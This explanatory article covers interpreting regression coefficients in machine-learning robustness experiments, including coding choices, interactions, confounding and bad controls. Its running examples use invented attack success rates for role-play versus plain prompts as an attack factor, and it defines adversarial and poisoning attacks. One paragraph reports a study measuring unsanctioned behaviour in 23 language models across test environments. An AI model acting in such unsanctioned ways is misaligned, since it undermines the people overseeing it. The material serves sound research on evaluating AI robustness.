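# Interpreting regression analyses of factor effects in machine learning robustness experiments

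## What a regression on experimental factors estimates

Regression analysis is a family of statistical methods for relating an outcome to one or more explanatory variables. Researchers who study how machine learning systems perform under attack or on unfamiliar data use it when an experiment varies several conditions at once, such as model size, prompt wording or the amount of corrupted training data, and they want to estimate the effect of each separately. The result is usually a table that lists a number, called a coefficient, for each condition.

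Suppose a regression of the share of successful attacks gives coefficients of 0.10 for a prompt style and −0.10 for model size. This could mean that the wording makes attacks work and that building larger models would prevent them. A more cautious interpretation is only that attacks on the larger models in this sample failed more often. The right interpretation depends on how the analysts coded the variables, on the other terms in the equation and, most of all, on whether the researchers set the condition themselves or only observed it.

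### Robustness experiments and their outcomes

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a model's capacity to keep predicting reliably when its input data change in specified ways. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. Distribution shift means that the data a model meets in use differ from its training data, often for non-malicious reasons such as weather, sensor noise or the passage of time. Data poisoning corrupts the training sample, whereas an evasion attack, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, perturbs an input after training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among the most widely studied.

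*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists accuracy under distribution shift, curves of accuracy against attack strength, and the attack success rate (ASR) among the common outcome measures. The ASR is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that no perturbation within a fixed size limit can turn into errors. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still gets right. The measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might cause more errors.

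For image classifiers, researchers often compute the ASR only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). The ASR then equals one minus the ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy, as *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) states. With 90% ordinary accuracy and 54% robust accuracy, the ASR is 1 − 54/90 = 40%.

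### Reading one row of the table

A factor is a condition that differs between runs of an experiment, and its values are called levels. For example, the factor "prompt style" might have the levels "plain" and "role-play". To include named levels in a regression equation, analysts code them as numbers. With two levels, they usually code one as 0, called the reference level, and the other as 1. A factor with more levels needs several such 0/1 variables, each comparing one level with the reference.

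With a single factor $X$, the linear regression is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the line leaves over. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, define $\beta_1$ as the difference in the average value of $Y$ between individuals whose values of $X$ differ by one unit. With more factors in the equation, a coefficient is the difference in the fitted outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one factor, the other terms held fixed. "Difference" is a safer word here than "change", since "change" suggests that somebody moved a unit from one level to another, and a regression needs no such move.

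The size of a coefficient depends on the unit in which the factor is measured. EGAP, a network of political scientists who run field experiments, points out in *10 Things to Know About Reading a Regression Table* that the coefficient for distance gets much larger when an analyst converts feet to miles. Coefficients for model size also differ when one paper measures it in billions of parameters and another in tenfold steps. Readers therefore can't rank factors by importance just by comparing the sizes of their coefficients.

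Researchers usually report a coefficient with its standard error, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary if they repeated the study. For reasonably large samples, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the coefficient. EGAP gives the example of an experiment on election observers at 2,004 polling stations in Ghana, where the coefficient for an observer's presence was −0.037 and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.01. The effect of observers on the rate of ballot stuffing may therefore have been anywhere from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of one. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the true value lies in this particular interval.

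### Two factors at once

Let $A$ be prompt style, with 0 for a plain request and 1 for a role-play framing, and let $B$ be model size, with 0 for a small model and 1 for a large one. A linear regression for the expected success rate $p$ is

$$p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 AB$$

Putting in zeros and ones gives each of the four conditions as a sum of coefficients, a layout that *Factorial versus multi‐arm multi‐stage designs for clinical trials with multiple treatments* uses for trials of two drugs. In words:

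- $\beta_0$, the intercept, is the success rate of plain requests to the small model.
- $\beta_1$ is the role-play rate minus the plain rate, for the small model.
- $\beta_2$ is the large model's rate minus the small model's rate, on plain requests.
- $\beta_3$ is the interaction: the role-play difference for the large model minus the role-play difference for the small one.

A success rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, but the right-hand side of a linear equation can. For yes-or-no outcomes many analysts prefer logistic regression, which keeps the same right-hand side and puts the logarithm of the odds on the left:

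$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 A + \gamma_2 B + \gamma_3 AB$$

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. Exponentiating the logistic coefficients gives odds and odds ratios. Here $e^{\gamma_0}$ is the odds of success for plain requests to the small model, $e^{\gamma_1}$ is the odds ratio of role-play to plain requests for that model, and $e^{\gamma_2}$ is the odds ratio of the large model to the small one on plain requests. For the interaction, $e^{\gamma_3}$ is the role-play odds ratio for the large model divided by the one for the small model. An interaction in odds ratios need not be an interaction in percentage points, so the choice of scale matters.

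### The same four rates, several "effects"

Here are four invented success rates, each from 200 attempts.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 10% |
| Role-play request | 30% | 50% |

Role-play is associated with an increase of 10 points on the small model and 40 points on the large one, so the interaction is 30 points. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other, so its value depends on the weights chosen for the average. With equal weights, the main effect of prompt style is 25 points. The larger model is associated with a decrease of 10 points on plain requests and an increase of 20 points on role-play requests, so the main effect of model size, also with equal weights, is an increase of 5 points.

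Which of these figures appears in the results table depends on the coding. According to Landsheer and van den Wittenboer (2015), in *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect*, the statistical language R codes two levels as 0 and 1 by default, and the usual alternative is −1 and +1. Both versions reproduce the four rates exactly, with these coefficients in percentage points:

| Term | 0/1 coding | −1/+1 coding |
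|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 20 | 27.5 |
| Prompt style | 10 | 12.5 |
| Model size | −10 | 2.5 |
| Prompt style × model size | 30 | 7.5 |

The coefficient for model size changes sign, so an author using the 0/1 column might write that larger models are harder to attack, while another using the other column might write the opposite from identical data. Zhao and Ding (2021) prove the general result in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*. Under 0/1 coding, a factor's coefficient is its effect when the other factor is at its reference level. UCLA's *What is effect coding* calls this a simple effect, to distinguish it from a main effect. Under −1/+1 coding, twice the coefficient is the equally weighted main effect, because −1 and +1 are two units apart, and four times the product's coefficient is the interaction.

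The word "effect" can refer to either of two quantities that differ by a factor of two. In the glossary of its handbook on experimental design, NIST defines the effect of a factor coded −1/+1 as half the difference between the average responses at its two levels. But the handbook's example on defective springs uses the full difference, listing an effect of 23 for a factor whose coefficient is 11.5.

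Changing the coding can also change a coefficient's significance test. The tutorial *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) simulates four conditions with means of 10, 20, 10 and 40 and five observations in each. Under 0/1 coding, the coefficient of the first factor is 0, with a p-value above 0.999. Under −1/+1 coding, it is −5, with a p-value of 0.040. It is negative only because the software assigned +1 to the first level. The interaction coefficient changes from 20 to 5, but its p-value is 0.040 under both codings. In the invented data, the uncertainty also depends on which effect is estimated. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points for the 10-point effect and from about 19 to 31 points for the 25-point effect. Repeated attempts on one model or one test item often are not independent.

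Zhao and Ding show that without the product term, the prompt coefficient is still a weighted average of the two separate effects, but the number of observations in each condition now sets the weights. Analysts might therefore choose a weighting without ever noticing. Equal numbers give a coefficient of 25 points. If the researchers had made 300 attempts per prompt style on the small model and only 100 on the large one, the small model's effect would get a weight of three quarters and the coefficient would be 17.5 points.

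Each of these correctly answers a different question, so researchers should first state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Zhao and Ding give the example of a pilot study before a larger rollout. In the invented example, a company that expected to send a third of its traffic to the large model would weight the two effects by two thirds and one third, and get 20 points. Simpler quantities need the same care. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and advises evaluators to define which they mean. It adds that generalised linear mixed models, which extend the regressions above, are established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

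The estimated effects also depend on how the factors are defined. *The marginality principle revisited* recounts an example by the statistician Dennis Lindley that can be adapted to language models. Suppose an attack succeeds 3% of the time when the user writes in English and 5% when the user writes in French, whether the developer's standing instructions are in English or French. User language then has a main effect, and there is no interaction. If we keep instruction language as one factor but replace user language with "same language" or "different language", the average success rate is 4% at every level of both factors, so there are no main effects, only an interaction. John Nelder, whose paper Lindley was discussing, replied that such recodings may not make practical sense. That is a fair answer, but deciding which factors do make sense requires knowledge of the subject.

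### Description, prediction and causal claims

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur divide the uses of regression into description, prediction and causal inference. A descriptive analysis characterises a population, for example by measuring how much attack success differs between the small and large models now on the market. A predictive analysis estimates the outcome for a new case, such as the success rate against an untested model. A causal analysis estimates what would happen under an intervention, such as training the same model with more parameters.

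A coefficient can serve one of these purposes and be useless for another. One of their examples is a logistic regression that predicts whether an air enema will clear a young child's bowel blockage. For well-hydrated children who had had symptoms for less than 12 hours, with no small-bowel obstruction and no lump a doctor could feel, the odds of success were 10.1, a probability of about 91%. The odds ratio for symptoms lasting more than 12 hours was 0.42, which lowers the odds to about 4.2 and the probability to 81%. A doctor could use this to judge a child's chances if the formula held up on new patients, which the original study did not formally check. But the difference does not establish that treating the same child sooner would have raised the probability of success by ten percentage points.

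Mixing up these purposes is common, at least in medicine. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur looked at 57 articles from three clinical journals in June 2022. Of the 36 that used regression, they judged that 25 misused it, most often by fitting an equation with many variables and no precise question. They also warn against reading every coefficient in such an equation as the causal effect of its variable, which Westreich and Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy".

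### Assigned and observed factors

A causal effect is a comparison of outcomes for the same unit under two levels of a factor. The unit may be a patient, a prompt or a training run, and an intervention sets the level. The textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* contrasts this with a predictive comparison, which is between different units. In its example, 100 patients receive a treatment with zero causal effect and 100 do not. If the healthier patients get the treatment, the treated group does better and the regression coefficient is positive. A treatment that helps everyone can also show no difference if doctors give it to the sickest patients.

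Researchers can see at most one of the two outcomes for any unit. For some factors in machine learning, they can come close to seeing both by sending the same request in two styles to identical copies of a model, so that only the style and the randomness in the replies differ. They cannot do this with the size of a finished model, because a small and a large model from the same company are separate products that may also differ in training data, safety training and release date.

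Random assignment is another way to handle the missing outcome. If chance decides which level each unit receives, the average outcome of the units at one level estimates what the other units would have averaged at that level. The coefficient then estimates an average causal effect for the units in the experiment.

An assigned factor is one whose level the researchers set for each run, ideally at random or in all combinations with the other factors. An observed factor is an existing property of the model or the data, so it may vary together with other properties. The word "factor" is used for both kinds. NIST defines factors as inputs that an investigator manipulates, but adds that some are beyond the experimenter's control. Regression output also reports both kinds in the same way, with a coefficient and a standard error. If the larger models in a sample also had more safety training and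 the regression omits that training, the coefficient for size will include part of the training's effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

When researchers randomise every factor, the warning about the Table 2 fallacy mostly does not apply. Zhao and Ding's results then give each coefficient in the full regression a causal meaning, under the weights that the coding implies. Many studies of AI systems, however, combine factors that researchers set with factors they only observe. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of a test environment affect unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models across 11 environments. They changed the environmental features, so the regression can estimate the effects of those changes. They also report that the six strategic features become neither more nor less influential as models grow more capable.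 They did not set the models' capability, so this finding describes a pattern across those 23 models, not what would happen if a developer made one of them more capable and changed nothing else.

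## When a coefficient equals a causal effect

When researchers assign every factor, the factors' coefficients can have a causal meaning even if the regression equation poorly describes how the outcome arises. The argument relies on potential outcomes, which are the results one unit would show under each condition it might receive.

### Potential outcomes with several factors

*Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2018) applies this idea to experiments with $K$ two-level factors. There are $2^K$ combinations of levels, and each unit has one potential outcome for each combination. With three factors, a training run has eight potential outcomes, and the researchers observe only one.

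This invented example has four planned training runs, each with its own random seed. Factor $A$ is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Factor $B$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. The entries are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Run | No augmentation, low rate | Augmentation, low rate | No augmentation, high rate | Augmentation, high rate |
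|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 38 | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 56 |
| Average | 40 | 45 | 40 | 50 |

A factorial effect is a contrast: the average of one half of the potential outcomes minus the average of the other half. For the main effect of augmentation on run $i$, the halves are the outcomes with and without it:

$$\tau_i = \frac{Y_i(1,0) + Y_i(1,1)}{2} - \frac{Y_i(0,0) + Y_i(0,1)}{2}$$

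where the first number in each bracket is the level of $A$ and the second the level of $B$. For run 1 this is 47 − 39 = 8 points. The other runs have effects of 6, 4 and 12 points, so the average effect is 7.5 points. For the interaction, one half contains the outcomes in which both factors have the same level. This gives 2.5 points, half the difference between the augmentation effects at the two learning rates (5 and 10 points), so the factor of two that complicates main effects turns up here as well.

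A table like this makes sense only under two assumptions. First, a run's outcome must depend on its own combination of factor levels and not on those of other runs. This assumption would fail if run 2 started from the finished weights of run 1. Second, each level must have only one version. If "high rate" covered several different schedules, run 1 would have several outcomes in that column.

### What random assignment does

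Suppose the researchers assign one run to each combination at random. There are 24 possible assignments, and each reveals four of the sixteen numbers. If runs 1 to 4 receive the combinations in the order of the columns, the researchers see 40, 38, 46 and 56, and the estimated main effect of augmentation is 47 − 43 = 4 points. If the runs receive them in the reverse order, the researchers see 50, 36, 50 and 40, and the estimate is 12 points.

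Over all 24 assignments the estimates range from −3 to 19, and their average is exactly 7.5. This happens because each number in the table turns up in 6 of the 24 assignments, so on average the observed outcomes reproduce the column averages. Dasgupta and colleagues prove the general result for experiments that assign the same number of units to each combination completely at random. All of the randomness comes from the assignment, so the proof holds for any numbers in the table. They don't have to follow a linear equation or a bell curve, and the effect can differ from run to run, as it does here.

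The usual textbook treatment instead defines a factor's effect as a parameter of a linear model. Dasgupta and colleagues object that the estimand should come from the scientific question, and that the linear model does not make clear which units the effect refers to or what happens when the effect varies among them. They concede that the usual approach works well for most industrial experiments, where the units are nearly interchangeable.

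Unbiasedness is a promise about the average over assignments, and a single experiment with four runs can easily miss by ten points. With $N$ units in total and $r$ units per combination, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2^{2(K-1)}\,r}\sum_z S^2(z) \;-\; \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}$$

Here $S^2(z)$ is the variance of the units' outcomes under combination $z$, and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect across units. In the example, the formula gives a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Researchers can estimate the first term if each combination has at least two units, but not the second, because a single unit's effect can't be observed. They normally leave the second term out, which makes the stated uncertainty slightly too large (6.4 points in the example) unless the effect is the same for every unit.

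### From averages to regression coefficients

A regression is saturated if it includes every interaction between the factors. It then has as many coefficients as there are combinations of factor levels, so it reproduces the average outcome for each combination exactly. Each coefficient is therefore a contrast of observed averages, and under random assignment it is an unbiased estimate of the same contrast of average potential outcomes.

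Coding determines which contrast. Beyond the 0/1 and −1/+1 codings, Zhao and Ding describe a way to get any weighting of two effects directly. The analyst subtracts a number $d$ between 0 and 1 from the 0/1 code of factor $B$ before forming the product term. The coefficient of $A$ then equals

$$(1-d)\times(\text{effect of } A \text{ when } B=0) \;+\; d\times(\text{effect of } A \text{ when } B=1)$$

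In the invented role-play data, the company that would send a third of its traffic to the large model can set $d = 1/3$, and the regression output will include its 20-point effect and the standard error. Setting $d$ to the share of observations with $B=1$ gives what econometricians call the average partial effect.

With three or more factors, this method works only for weights that treat the other factors as independent. If the large model received mostly French requests and the small one mostly English, generally no choice of $d$ values would give the prompt effect for that mix of traffic unless there were no three-way interaction. Analysts can always calculate the weighted average from the separate averages instead.

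The drawback of saturated regressions is their size. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, more than most researchers can afford to run. Analysts then usually fit an unsaturated regression, which leaves out some or all of the interactions. With two factors and no product term, Zhao and Ding show that the weight on the effect of $A$ at level $b$ of the other factor is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1/n_{0b} + 1/n_{1b}}$$

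where $n_{0b}$ and $n_{1b}$ are the numbers of observations without and with $A$ at that level. The better-measured effect gets more weight. If the effects are constant across units, these weights give the smallest possible variance.

The unsaturated coefficient is biased when the analyst wanted other weights. In the role-play example with 300 attempts per prompt style on the small model and 100 on the large one, it was 7.5 points below the equally weighted effect, and more data in the same proportions would not shrink that gap. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 45 points in every condition, the unsaturated regression lowers the standard error from about 3.7 to 3.2 points, which is too small a gain to justify the bias. If the effects on the two models had differed by only 2 points, the bias would have been half a point and the unsaturated regression would have been the better choice.

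Zhao and Ding call the saturated regression the safer option when the sample is large enough, because nobody can verify that an omitted interaction is exactly zero. The choice matters less for equally weighted effects when every combination of factor levels has the same number of observations, because dropping an interaction under −1/+1 coding then leaves all the other coefficients unchanged.

Economists often take the riskier option of leaving interactions out of the regression. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading journals between 2007 and 2017 and found that 19 left them out. Significance tests from such regressions have more power if the interactions are zero, but are invalid otherwise.

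The ordinary formula for standard errors assumes that outcomes vary equally in all conditions. The robust formula, named after Eicker, Huber and White, allows the variation to differ. Zhao and Ding prove that in large, completely randomised experiments, robust standard errors for a saturated regression are about right or somewhat too large, so confidence intervals based on them are valid, though sometimes wider than necessary. For an unsaturated regression, their proof also requires the omitted interactions to be zero. They don't consider the ordinary formula, because it lacks such a guarantee even with one treatment and one control group.

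These results about uncertainty depend on how the researchers assigned the factors. If they randomised whole groups of prompts together, they need a formula that accounts for the groups. The link between coefficients and averages is arithmetic, so it holds for any data, including data from factors that nobody assigned.

### Leaving out a second factor

A short calculation in *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* gives the size of the omitted-variable bias in the coefficient of $A$. Suppose the correct equation, without an interaction, is

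$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 B + \varepsilon$$

and describe how $B$ goes along with $A$ by a second regression:

$$B = \delta_0 + \delta_1 A + \nu$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$Y = (\beta_0 + \beta_2\delta_0) + (\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1)A + (\varepsilon + \beta_2\nu)$$

The coefficient of $A$ in the short regression is therefore $\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1$, which is its coefficient in the long regression plus the effect of the omitted factor times the slope from regressing the omitted factor on $A$.

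When both factors are coded 0/1, the slope from regressing $B$ on $A$ is the share with $B = 1$ when $A = 1$ minus the share with $B = 1$ when $A = 0$. Let $A$ be large model size and $B$ extensive safety training. Suppose size raises the attack success rate by 5 points and safety training lowers it by 30. If 80% of the large models and 20% of the small ones had the training, the slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the short coefficient for size, which leaves out safety training, is 5 − 30 × 0.6 = −13 points. Larger models look safer in this sample, although size itself makes attacks easier.

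The extra term disappears if the omitted factor has no effect or if its slope is zero. Researchers can make the slope exactly zero by design, by giving the same share of large and small models the safety training. Random assignment makes it zero only on average. Suppose 20 of 40 training runs have property $B$, and researchers choose 20 runs at random to receive $A$. The shares with $B$ will typically differ by about 0.16 between the groups. If the effect of $B$ is 30 points, this difference shifts the coefficient by about 5 points up or down. The shift is part of the chance variation that the standard error measures. Random assignment also makes the slope zero on average for properties that nobody has thought of or measured.

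However, randomisation alone does not make two assigned factors uncorrelated. Researchers might randomly assign 300 runs to neither treatment, 300 to both and 100 to each treatment alone. Three quarters of the runs with $A$ would then also receive $B$, compared with one quarter of the runs without $A$. The slope of $B$ on $A$ would be 0.5, and a regression of the outcome on $A$ alone would mix the effects of $A$ and $B$.

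With observed factors, the usual remedy is to measure $B$ and add it to the regression. This works if the equation is right and includes every confounder, which nobody can prove, as *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* notes. It also requires overlap. If no small model in the sample had extensive safety training, the estimate for such a model would be an extrapolation from the equation. An analyst who suspects an important omitted factor but has no data on it can still use the formula for a sensitivity analysis, trying plausible values for the factor's effect and its slope to see whether the conclusion holds.

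The calculation does not carry over unchanged to logistic regression. Suppose that $A$ raises the success rate from 20% to 50% at one level of $B$ and from 50% to 80% at the other. The odds ratio is 4 at both levels. If the two levels of $B$ are equally common and unrelated to $A$, the overall rates are 35% and 65%, and the odds ratio without $B$ in the equation is about 3.4. The odds ratio changes even though there is no confounding, because odds ratios do not average the way differences do. The change is noticeable when the outcome is common, as successful attacks often are.

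### Adjusting for a consequence of the factor

Adding a post-treatment variable, one that the factor itself can change, often makes the coefficient a worse estimate of the factor's effect, even though the formula might suggest that adding variables is always safer. For example, researchers might assign a training method and measure both clean accuracy, on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy. The arrows in the diagram point from causes to effects.

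```
training method --> clean accuracy --> robust accuracy
                          ^                   ^
                          |                   |
                          +-- data quality ---+
```

In this example, the method raises robust accuracy only by raising clean accuracy. The quality of each run's data sample affects both accuracies, and nobody has measured it. Because the researchers randomised the method, regressing robust accuracy on the method alone gives the correct total effect.

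When clean accuracy is added to the regression, the method's coefficient compares runs that used different methods but reached the same clean accuracy. If data quality played no role, this coefficient would be zero, because the method affects robust accuracy only through clean accuracy, which the regression now holds fixed. But a run that reached the same clean accuracy without the better method probably had better data. Better data also raise robust accuracy, so the better method looks harmful.

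Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give formulas for this diagram when all relationships are linear and all variables are in units of standard deviations. Let the effect of the method on clean accuracy be 0.5, that of clean on robust accuracy 0.4, and those of data quality on clean and robust accuracy 0.6 and 0.5. The total effect of the method is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. After adjustment for clean accuracy, the coefficient is

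$$-\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.5^2} = -0.2$$

Adjustment has made an improvement look like a harm of the same size. The direction of the error depends on the signs of the effects, so adjustment can also exaggerate a benefit.

*Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* gives a similar example with an invented child-care programme. The programme raises every child's IQ by 10 or 15 points, partly by improving parenting. When the analyst adds observed parenting quality to the regression, the programme's coefficient is −1.5. Treated parents who still show poor parenting are those the programme could not help, and their children would have scored low anyway. Untreated parents with poor parenting include many who would have improved with the programme.

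Something similar may explain a puzzle in epidemiology that Cinelli and colleagues recount. Babies of smokers have a higher risk of death than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship reverses. Smoking can lower birth weight. A small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous. Selecting a sample can cause the same bias as adding a variable to the regression. For example, researchers who analyse only the training runs that reached some minimum clean accuracy are in effect adjusting for clean accuracy.

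Sometimes the question is whether the method would still change robust accuracy if clean accuracy stayed fixed. Adjusting for clean accuracy can answer this, but only if the analyst also accounts for every common cause of the two accuracies, and randomising the method does not control for them. The same problem arises when someone treats effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, as the effect of a training method.

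Whether a variable comes before or after the factor does not by itself determine whether adjusting for it causes bias. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a consequence of the factor that has no connection with the outcome, such as the size of a log file, reduces precision but does not introduce bias. Adjusting for some variables that precede the factor does introduce bias. For instance, adjusting for a variable that affects only the factor magnifies any remaining confounding. In a randomised experiment, the useful variables to add are those that precede the factor and predict the outcome, such as the difficulty of a test item, because they reduce the unexplained variation.

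### Why the rows of one table differ

A regression with the right adjustments for estimating one factor's effect usually does not have the right ones for the others. Overlooking this is the Table 2 fallacy, named after the table in which medical papers often print all the coefficients of a regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) uses the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke as an example. It assumes that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of infection, and that age, smoking and infection all affect the risk of stroke.

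A logistic regression on all three variables then gives three kinds of effect in adjacent rows of the results table. The coefficient for HIV reflects its total effect. The coefficient for smoking excludes any effect smoking has by raising the chance of HIV infection, and the coefficient for age excludes any effect age has through smoking and infection. To estimate total effects, the analyst needs a separate regression for each variable: HIV, smoking and age for the effect of HIV; smoking and age for the effect of smoking; and age alone for the effect of age.

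Next, Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, because adjusting for smoking blocks the connection between HIV and the unmeasured cause. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is too, because age and the unmeasured cause both affect smoking, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between age and the unmeasured cause.

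Release date, model size and safety training could form the same kind of chain in a comparison of language models. Newer models tend to be larger, and developers may give larger models more safety training. If a regression includes safety training, the coefficient for size would leave out the part of size's effect that comes through safety training.

Interactions have the same problem. If the effect of HIV differs between smokers and non-smokers, the difference may be real but come from the unmeasured cause, in which case giving up smoking would not change the effect of HIV. Similarly, if prompt style is assigned but model size is only observed, an interaction between them may come from an unmeasured cause related to size, and changing a model's size might not change the effect of prompt style.

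According to *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, interpreting two coefficients causally requires imagining one intervention that changes the first variable but not the second, and another that changes the second but not the first. A fully randomised factorial experiment carries out both interventions, so no assigned factor causes another. If the regression also includes variables that were not assigned, such as the model's developer or the length of its replies, interpreting their coefficients causally needs separate justification.

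Westreich and Greenland recommend printing only the estimates for the main factor and listing the adjustment variables in a footnote, or stating what kind of effect each row estimates. Five years later, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, still described the fallacy as common.

### What random assignment leaves open

Even a perfect experiment does not show how a factor produces its effect. *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* compares randomised experiments to a black box: researchers know what went in and what came out. An experiment can show that augmentation raises robust accuracy without showing whether the model learned different features or merely overfitted less. To find out, researchers need further interventions or assumptions.

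The estimate also applies only to the levels in the experiment. Researchers who train models with 0.1% and 1% poisoned data can estimate how results differ between those two rates. A linear regression fits a straight line through the results, but two points can't show whether the effect levels off in between or jumps at 2%. The baseline is also a level, so an improvement over a weak standard training method may disappear against a well-tuned one.

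Random assignment gives a study internal validity, meaning that the causal conclusion is right for the units in the study. External validity means that the conclusion also holds for other units. It requires either a random sample from a wider population or some argument that the studied units resemble that population. Psychologists who experiment on university students face this problem, and so do researchers who train small image classifiers because large ones cost too much.

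Finally, random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of whatever they assigned, which may include more than the factor's name suggests. Around 1970, researchers randomly assigned school classes to watch *The Electric Company*, a television programme meant to help children learn to read. Some teachers used it in addition to their normal reading lessons and others in place of them. The experiment therefore estimated the effect of making the programme available. Teachers chose how to use it, so any comparison of the two uses was observational, even though the classes had been randomly assigned to the programme.

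A bundled factor is one whose levels differ in several respects at once. If role-play prompts are also longer than plain ones, their coefficient is the combined effect of role-play and length. Task types that differ in both subject and difficulty have the same problem. No regression on such data can separate the effects, because the differences never occur separately, but adding another condition can. To separate the physiological effect of breast milk from that of nursing, the textbook proposes a third group of babies who drink breast milk from a bottle. The equivalent for prompts would be a plain request padded to the length of the role-play version.

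## Comparisons of existing models and images

Many robustness studies compare existing models because testing them takes far fewer resources than training new ones. The developers of those models chose size, training data and design together, for their own reasons. Every factor in such a comparison is therefore an observed factor, and its coefficient partly reflects how developers tend to combine these choices.

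### A regression on 36 vision models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers. The models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each model had to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under six categories of alteration: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, new backgrounds, simulated noise and weather, and artistic renditions. The outcome is the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the six categories, counting only images that the model initially classified correctly.

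The researchers fitted three equations, with both factors on a logarithmic scale. The coefficients are in percentage points of ASR.

| Factors in the equation | Tenfold more training images | Tenfold more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | −3.16 | |
| Model size only | | −13.39 |
| Both | −0.46 | −12.53 |

The data coefficient shrinks by 85% when the regression also includes model size, so most of the apparent effect of data is associated with model size. The abstract gives only the single-factor figures and describes them in causal terms (a tenfold increase in data "reduces" the ASR by 3.2%).

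The omitted-variable formula shows how much size must go along with data to produce the drop:

$$\frac{3.16 - 0.46}{12.53} \approx 0.22$$

In this sample, models with ten times the training images typically had about 10^0.22, or roughly 1.6, times the parameters. The figure of 3.16 therefore describes the two increases combined. The same calculation in the other direction gives an exponent of (13.39 − 12.53) / 0.46, or about 1.9, so models with ten times the parameters typically had roughly 80 times the training images.

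This arithmetic assumes that all the fits are ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. For the two-factor equation, Zimmerli and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which replaces two correlated variables with two uncorrelated combinations of them. They then fitted a linear equation to the combinations and converted it back to the original variables. If the analyst keeps both combinations, the result is identical to ordinary least squares, so the extra step does not help separate the factors. Dropping one combination changes the result, and the formula no longer holds exactly.

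The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.63 between the two factors, while the paper reports 0.59. In the paper's table of models, the raw sizes have a correlation of 0.59, but their logarithms, which the equation uses, have a correlation of about 0.65. Rounding accounts for the difference between 0.63 and 0.65. Ordinary least squares on the per-model figures gives −0.45 and −12.5, which nearly match the published equation, so the formula does apply here.

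The paper reports no error bars. The same recalculation gives standard errors of about 1.6 points for data and 4.8 for size, even on the generous assumption that the models are independent. The 95% interval for the data coefficient runs from about −3.7 to 2.8. This includes both zero and the single-factor figure of −3.16, so the two-factor fit is only weak evidence that data doesn't matter.

A single model can change the sign of a regression coefficient. ViT-MAE, which had 1.2 million training images, has an ASR of 66%, far above that of any other model. It was not designed to classify ImageNet, so the researchers froze it and trained only a final layer, and its ordinary accuracy is 52%. Removing ViT-MAE changes the data coefficient in the two-factor equation from −0.4 to about +0.9.

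### Prediction or intervention

Zimmerli and colleagues defend the single-factor equations by arguing that nobody trains huge models on small datasets or small models on huge datasets, so an equation in which model size and dataset size grow together still describes realistic training.

The single-factor equation is the correct one for predicting a new model's ASR when only the number of training images is known, provided developers go on combining size and data as they did in this sample. The number of images then also gives information about the model's unknown size, which would be lost by holding size fixed.

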